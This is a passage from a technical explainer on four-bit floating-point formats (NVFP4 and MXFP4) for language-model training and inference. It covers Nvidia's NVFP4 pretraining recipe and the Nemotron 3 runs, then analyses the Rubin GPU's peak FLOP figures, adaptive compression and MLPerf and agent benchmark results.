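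|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 6 | 3.21 | 0.09 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −2.2 | −4 | −2.14 | 0.06 | −2 | −2 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The average error is about 0.05 in NVFP4 and 0.23 in MXFP4. Rounding the MXFP4 factor down to 0.5 would clip 3.3 to 3 but fit the small values better, lowering the average error to 0.15. The example is close to the worst case for MXFP4, because a largest value just above 3 leaves the numbers 4 and 6 unused. If the largest value were 6, both formats would use a factor of 1 and give the same results.

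### Nvidia's training study

Running a finished model in four bits requires rounding once per layer. Training is harder because each step builds on weights that earlier rounded steps produced. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) fell. DeepSeek's loss gap between FP8 and BF16 training was below 0.25%.

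| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Code | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, FP8 scored 62.62 and NVFP4 scored 62.58. Nvidia suspected that the drop in code scores was noise, and a later experiment makes that plausible. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two other models three times each with Nvidia's recipe. On the larger one, code scores varied by 6.8% between identical runs, more than the 4.8% drop in Nvidia's study, while the final training loss varied by only 0.06%. Benchmark scores are therefore too noisy to show a small drop in quality, but the 1.5% gap in loss is almost certainly real.

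### The recipe

Nvidia used FP4 only for the matrix multiplications in the linear layers and kept the rest of the model in BF16 or 32-bit precision, much as DeepSeek had done with FP8. Training still failed when every linear layer ran in FP4, and Nvidia needed four further measures.

It kept the linear layers in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, or 16% of all linear layers. Tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters showed that higher precision matters most at the end of the network. Training was stable with the last four blocks in BF16, but not with the first four.

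The random Hadamard transform spreads outliers over their neighbours. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1 and −1, apart from a common factor, so multiplying by it adds and subtracts values. It turns 8, 1, −1 and 0 into 4, 3, 5 and 4. The largest value falls from 8 to 5, and none of the others is small enough to round to zero. The software applies matching transforms to both inputs of a multiplication, and they cancel out: (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. The transform would make some patterns worse, such as 5, 5, 5 and 5, which becomes 10, 0, 0 and 0. Flipping signs at random beforehand makes this unlikely. Nvidia transforms 16 values at a time, and only in the multiplication that computes the gradients of the weights.

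Two-dimensional scaling makes each weight round to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass reads it along its columns, and the hardware needs blocks that run in the direction of reading. With one-dimensional blocks, a weight could therefore fall in a different block in each pass and round to two different values, so the gradients would be computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. Nvidia instead gives each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale factor, which applies in both directions. Activations and gradients keep the finer blocks of 16 values.

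Gradients also need stochastic rounding. After scaling, a gradient of 0.1 lies between the FP4 numbers 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0, so many small gradients would become 0. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1, but it makes the error on individual values larger. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training failed when Nvidia used stochastic rounding on weights or activations.

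When Nvidia removed any one of these measures partway through the 12-billion-parameter run, or kept fewer layers in BF16, the loss got worse. Switching only the forward pass to higher-precision BF16 for the last 18% of training cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of all the computation done in BF16.

Nvidia also compared the two FP4 formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 in NVFP4 and 2.5% higher in MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which means roughly 36% more training time, since both formats run at the same peak speed.

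### Evidence from other research

Academic groups were working on the same problem. According to Agrusa and colleagues, *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) identified stochastic rounding as important in the backward pass. *Quartet* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) described MXFP4 training with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. In those laws, rounding errors in the forward pass act like having fewer parameters, and bias in the backward pass acts like having less data. A developer can compensate with a bigger model or a longer run, but either one reduces the time that FP4 saves. A format that is 1.3 times as fast but needs 36% more tokens saves no time.

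Later methods reduce the accuracy lost by training in FP4. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) replaces stochastic rounding with a method that is also unbiased but has less than half the error. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a loss gap to BF16 of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and 0.59% with the paper's additions. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends FP4 to parts of attention, but uses BF16 for the matrix products most sensitive to rounding. Its FP4 runs were simulated on older GPUs, so they tested accuracy but not speed.

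Most of these experiments were small. Panferov and colleagues went up to 1.9 billion parameters and 38 billion tokens, and *TetraJet-v2* (2025) went up to 370 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and 212 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, Red Hat and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, found that small experiments can mislead, because the ranking of the recipes they compared did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

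Researchers combined the best parts of several recipes and trained models on a trillion tokens, with the last 15% of layers in BF16. The gap to BF16 training was just under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81% for one with 30 billion. With Nvidia's 2025 recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. When the researchers put every linear layer of the smaller model in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. In an earlier test of a similar recipe, small models had needed no BF16 layers.

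That failure may depend on the architecture. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. The model normalises its internal values more strictly than most, which may have helped. The developers switched to BF16 when the learning rate began to fall, as Nvidia had recommended, and planned to continue to 6 trillion tokens.

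### The Nemotron 3 models

The largest published four-bit training runs are Nvidia's own. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the company trained the model in NVFP4 from start to finish. In a side experiment, Nvidia switched to an eight-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so the company kept the four-bit version.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model, with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so the company copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the NVFP4 run. At the end of these branches, the NVFP4 loss was higher by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%, respectively.

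These gaps are smaller than in the earlier studies, but a short period of BF16 training may not undo all the effects of training on trillions of tokens in FP4. The last figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the run was going wrong at that point, with the loss rising in both formats.

Training broke down twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to the output layer, where it had begun adding up gradients in BF16 instead of 32-bit precision to save time. Going back to 32 bits fixed the problem. The second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so FP4 arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, although earlier training in FP4 could have left the model fragile. Nvidia went back to the 15-trillion-token mark, began lowering the learning rate early and shortened the run to 20 trillion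 tokens.

The finished model outscored other open base models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, on most of the tests Nvidia ran. Four-bit training can therefore produce a strong large model, at least at Nvidia, which designed the format and the chips.

### Serving a finished model in four bits

A model trained in NVFP4 still has to be converted to four bits afterward, because the training software keeps the weights in higher precision and rounds them anew at each step. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in both BF16 and NVFP4 for this reason. Developers can also convert a model trained in BF16 or FP8 to four bits. Converting a model is much easier than training one in four bits because it involves no gradients.

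Models lose little accuracy when converted to NVFP4. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4, scores fell by 1% or less on its key language tests. Red Hat (2026), which makes software for serving models, found that large models scored close to the originals, while results for small ones varied more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 and NVFP4 versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super on 13 measures. The NVFP4 version scored 0.15 points lower on average. Both versions scored 52.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The largest drop, from 24.4 to 22.1, was on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

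### Why four times the peak is not four times the speed

Blackwell's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, but a training run speeds up by less because part of the work stays in higher precision. If a share p of the original time becomes r times faster, the whole run becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/r)

times faster. As an illustration, suppose that 85% of the work runs four times faster and 15% does not change. The run is then 1 / (0.15 + 0.2125) = 2.8 times faster. With Blackwell Ultra's ratio of six it would be 3.4 times faster, and even with infinitely fast FP4 it could not exceed 6.7.

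| Comparison | Ratio of dense peaks | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 85% of BF16 work moved to FP4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: NVFP4 on Blackwell Ultra against FP8 on Blackwell | 3 | 1.9 |
| Dory1.0-4B: NVFP4 against BF16 | 4 to 6, depending on the chip | 1.2 |

Measured gains are even smaller, with Dory1.0-4B training only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. The formula gives the same speedup if just 22% of the work runs four times faster. The model is small, so matrix multiplications probably take up a smaller share of its training time than they would in a large model. FP4 also adds work, such as the Hadamard transforms and an extra pass through memory to find each tensor's largest value.

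The middle row comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* (2026) reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs using NVFP4 finished the test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell GPUs using FP8 in the previous round. The newer chip's faster softmax and larger memory may account for part of the gain, so the effect of the number format alone is probably smaller. But the result does include any extra training needed because of four-bit rounding, since the clock runs until the model reaches the target quality.

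## Rubin's two FP4 figures and the first measured results (2026)

Nvidia presented Rubin, the successor to Blackwell Ultra, in detail at the CES trade show in January 2026. Nvidia gives two NVFP4 peaks for the GPU, 50 PFLOPS for inference and 35 for training. The training figure is the dense peak, while the inference figure depends on adaptive compression, which makes data sparse while the model runs.

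### Where the 35 PFLOPS come from

Rubin again joins two dies of the largest printable size, now on a 3-nanometre process. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) trace its dense peak to three changes from Blackwell. The number of processor blocks rises from 160 to 224, each block does twice as many FP4 multiply-adds per clock, and the clock goes from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz:

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 GHz = 35 PFLOPS

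The gain over Blackwell is a factor of 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5. Blackwell Ultra already had part of the wider arithmetic, so the gain over that chip is only a factor of 2.3.

Nvidia doubled the width for FP8 and FP4 but not for BF16, where Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell. Dense FP4 on Rubin is almost nine times as fast as BF16, compared with four times on Blackwell and six on Blackwell Ultra. Chu and colleagues conclude that Nvidia expects most work to move to the shorter formats. Developers who stay with BF16 gain little speed per watt, because Rubin can draw 2,300 watts, about 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's maximum. Nvidia also offers an 1,800-watt profile, which it considers the most efficient.

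| Comparison | Older chip, PFLOPS | Rubin, PFLOPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin with adaptive compression, Blackwell dense FP4 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Dense FP4 | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| FP4 with sparsity on both chips | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Dense FP4, Blackwell Ultra | 15 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Dense BF16 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |

Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain, comparing Rubin's 50 PFLOPS with Blackwell's dense figure of 10 PFLOPS. At Blackwell's launch, the company had led with the sparse figure of 20 PFLOPS. The labels confused specialists too. SemiAnalysis reported the 50 PFLOPS as a dense figure in March 2025, then gave Rubin's dense peak as 33.3 PFLOPS and finally as 35.

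Nvidia did drop the die-counting part of "Jensen math" in late December 2025, when it renamed the Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72.

### Adaptive compression

In February 2026 Chu and colleagues described the feature as skipping zeros that already occur in the data. Skipping a zero cannot change the result, so accuracy would not suffer, and the speed would depend on how many zeros a model produced. They expected developers to use it more than the old 2:4 sparsity because it needs no pruning. They also thought it "very possible" that the 50 PFLOPS was "purely marketing", and reported that many engineers doubted the feature would work well.

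In its July account of the architecture, Nvidia said Rubin can instead impose the 2:4 pattern on activations at run time, keeping two values in each group of four and discarding the others even if they are not zero. Developers can prune weights in advance, but activations change with every input, so the hardware has to choose which values to keep each time.

Nvidia's main example is attention. For each token, an attention layer compares a query (Q) with the keys (K) of other tokens and gives each one a score. After softmax, the layer uses the scores to average the tokens' values (V). On Rubin this works as follows:

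1. The Tensor Cores multiply the queries by the keys densely, so every token gets a score.
2. The chip compresses the scores as it reads them from the Tensor Cores' own memory. It keeps two of every four and records their positions.
3. Softmax processes only the remaining scores, which halves the number of exponentials.
4. The Tensor Cores multiply the resulting proportions by the values at the sparse rate. The output is dense, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

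Only softmax and the value multiplication get faster, by about two times according to Nvidia. If these two steps and the query-key multiplication each took a third of the time, the whole layer would run 1.5 times as fast.

The loss of accuracy depends on the scores. If four neighbouring tokens score 6, 5, 1 and 0, softmax over the group gives them weights of about 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 and 0.002, so dropping the last two changes almost nothing. If all four score 6, each gets a quarter of the weight, and dropping any two loses half the information. Most groups in a long text probably resemble the first case, but several adjacent tokens can matter at once, for example when they spell out a long number.

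Nvidia called this use of sparsity "simple, safe, and effective". In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) replied that the company had published no accuracy data and that discarding half the attention scores was "not obviously free".

Nvidia showed accuracy results in August at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that most models need no changes or fine-tuning and that developers turn the feature on with a flag. The feature can also skip near-zero values in the layers around attention. On a Qwen3.5 model with nearly 400 billion parameters, sparse results were close to dense ones across the benchmarks shown. Nvidia also presented two nearly identical portraits, one in dense BF16 and the other in sparse NVFP4, a comparison ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data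 point".

The benchmark results are good evidence against a large loss of quality in that model. They are weaker evidence about small models, which may have less redundancy, and about very long contexts, where sparse attention would save the most time.

The speed is also uncertain. Ibarra and colleagues say that sparse multiplications run at twice the dense rate, which would give 70 PFLOPS, not 50. One possible explanation is that Nvidia assumes a mixture, since a workload with 60% of its operations at the sparse rate would average exactly 50:

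1 / (0.4/35 + 0.6/70) = 50 PFLOPS

Limits on power or data movement could also keep the chip below 70. Either way, the 50 PFLOPS figure is a poor guide to the speed of a model that runs densely.

### Training results

MLPerf Training v6.1, published in November 2026, was the first round of the industry's training benchmark to include Rubin. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin's performance per GPU with Blackwell Ultra's, using the same number of GPUs for both.

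| Benchmark | Task | GPUs | Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model pretraining | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language model pretraining | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model pretraining | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

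The DeepSeek-V3 run took 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 on Blackwell Ultra. All the gains are below the 2.3-fold increase in dense FP4, as expected when part of the work is not matrix multiplication.

But the 2.3 ratio applies only to runs that use FP4 on both chips. When CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, trained DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell Ultra for the June round, it used MXFP8, an 8-bit format. Blackwell Ultra is no faster than Blackwell in FP8, so Rubin's dense FP8 peak is about 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's. A twofold gain between two FP8 runs would fall well short of that increase.

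Neither chip comes close to its peak on this model. Nvidia reports that its best software for JAX, a programming framework, reached 1,025 TFLOPS per Blackwell Ultra GPU while training DeepSeek-V3. That is a fifth of the chip's dense FP8 peak and 7% of its dense FP4 peak. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few of its many expert sub-networks, which are spread across different GPUs, so much of the training time goes to moving data between chips. Faster links may explain why Rubin gained more on this benchmark than on the others.

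The results also come from early software. Rubin can run routines written for Blackwell, but Ibarra and colleagues expect programmers to rewrite many of them to reach full speed. Nvidia has already shortened three of its training times in unverified reruns with newer software.

### CoreWeave's tenfold gain

Inference measurements vary much more, mainly because a server's output depends on its interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives. A server can process many users' requests together and respond slowly to each, or serve fewer users and respond faster.

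In July 2026 CoreWeave reported that a Rubin rack produced up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, which has 72 Blackwell GPUs. Both ran DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4 with all the major software optimizations. The tenfold gain was at about 150 tokens per second per user.

Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB200 figures came from 2025 software. They adjusted for differences in how the two benchmarks counted power, then compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300, the equivalent rack with Blackwell Ultra.

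| Tokens per second per user | Gain over GB200, 2025 software | Gain over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 at low speeds | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 |

They accept that it is fair in some ways to compare an early Rubin system with an early Blackwell one, since software will improve on both. But the current figures are the relevant ones for a customer choosing between racks today. They also warn against relying on the ratio of 5.4, because the GB300 is at the very end of its range at that speed.

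Rubin's cost advantage is smaller because the GPU is more expensive to own and run. SemiAnalysis estimates $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. Compared with the GB200 on current software, Rubin's tokens cost about a third less at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and two-thirds less at 200.

CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified its results. The test consisted of single requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, on a model that few customers still use. A larger model or longer conversations might favour Rubin more, because they put more pressure on memory. The test does not appear to have used sparse activations, so the results probably reflect the chip's dense performance.

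### MLPerf inference and the agent benchmarks

MLPerf Inference v6.1, from September 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because both generations used current software and had to keep at least 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy. The ratios below compare throughput per GPU, calculated by dividing the throughputs in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* by the number of GPUs. Rubin's entries were previews.

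| Rubin's gain over the GB300, per GPU | No time limit | Moderate limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The moderate limit is 80 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 seconds per response for Qwen3-VL. The strict limits are 15 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds, respectively. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* leads with "up to 3.7x", the highest of the six ratios. Without a time limit, Rubin's gain is smaller than the 2.3-fold increase in dense FP4.

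Tests with AI agents show much larger gains. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent, including the pauses while it uses tools. Nvidia reported that Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on the DeepSeek V4-Pro model, at 160 tokens per second per user. The benchmark is independent, but Nvidia ran the test itself and published the result as pending SemiAnalysis' review. At Hot Chips, Nvidia showed the gain rising with the number of tokens per second each user receives, so 30 is the top of a range.

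MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a new benchmark published in November, also tests agents and checks that they complete their tasks correctly. Nvidia (2026) reported more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Koparkar (2026) gives the underlying figures in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*:

| Kimi K3 | GB300 | Rubin |
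|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous queries | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 |

Per GPU, the gain is 28-fold. The GB300 handled only one query per GPU and exceeded the required 50 tokens per second, so a configuration closer to that minimum might have narrowed the gap. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had verified the GB300 result but not Rubin's.

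### How serving gains can exceed the gain in FLOPs

Memory bandwidth tends to limit token generation, and each user's stored context adds to the data a GPU has to read. Rubin reads memory at up to 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Chu and colleagues expected the first units to reach only about 20 terabytes per second, because suppliers were struggling to make memory that fast.

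A response-time limit can multiply the advantage. Suppose an older system needs 4 milliseconds per step to read the weights, and each user adds a little more time. At 200 tokens per second per user, a step may take 5 milliseconds, which leaves 1 millisecond for the users. A system 2.8 times as fast reads the weights in 1.43 milliseconds and has 3.57 left. Each user also takes 2.8 times less time, so it can serve

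3.57 × 2.8 = 10

times as many. At 50 tokens per second, each step may take 20 milliseconds, and the same calculation gives only 3.25 times as many users. At 250, the older system has no time left for users at all and the ratio is infinite. Real servers are more complicated, but this explains why the measured gains are largest near the older system's limit.

Links between GPUs matter for the same reason, because time spent waiting for another chip also counts toward the limit. Rubin doubles NVLink's bandwidth and reduces the delay with a new way of confirming that data has arrived. It also computes softmax faster, because each processor block can calculate four times as many 16-bit exponentials per clock as Blackwell's.

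Rubin can also store weights in three bits. Each weight is an index into a table of eight FP8 values, and a block of 512 weights shares one table. This takes 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 in NVFP4. Kimi K3's weights would shrink from 1,575 gigabytes to 1,094 and fit on four GPUs instead of six. The multiplication runs in FP8, at half the FP4 peak, so the format helps only when memory is the bottleneck. Ibarra and colleagues note that the three-bit format will not always be more accurate than NVFP4, which adjusts its scale for every 16 weights.

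Software accounts for another part. Nvidia says software alone raised its MLPerf inference performance by up to 1.6 times between two rounds. Comparing a new chip running new software with an old chip running old software credits such gains to the hardware.

### From FLOPs to tokens per megawatt

Nvidia now puts less emphasis on FLOPs. At Hot Chips it ranked tokens per watt and time to first token above raw FLOPs, because its customers have limited power and earn money from tokens. It titled its August announcement *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

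Tokens per megawatt is closer than peak FLOP figures to what a customer buys, since it reflects memory, interconnects and software as well as arithmetic. But it depends on the model, the response speed, the age of the older system's software and how the tester counts power. Rubin's gain over the GB300 on this measure ranges from about 2x to 30x, a wider spread than in the table of peak figures.

Nvidia still quotes FLOP figures, rating a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre at 2 zettaflops (2 million PFLOPS) for inference and 1.4 for training, again a ratio of 50 to 35. The inference figure implies 40,000 GPUs at 50 PFLOPS each, which leaves 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of processors, networking and cooling. A GPU alone can draw 2.3 kilowatts, so the GPUs would probably have to run below full power and may not all be able to reach the quoted peak at once.

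### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four dies per package and 100 PFLOPS of FP4. This is exactly twice Rubin's inference figure, so it probably also assumes adaptive compression. If so, the dense peak would be about 70 PFLOPS. Nvidia named the planned rack NVL576 after its 576 dies, which would be in 144 GPU packages. Such early figures can change considerably. Nvidia first advertised Rubin's memory bandwidth as 13 terabytes per second and later raised it to 22.

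Ibarra and colleagues describe Rubin as a modest revision of Blackwell's architecture and Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028, as a new family with stacked chips that will require programmers to rewrite many of their routines. Feynman will also have instructions for moving sparse data without loading or storing values the calculation does not need.
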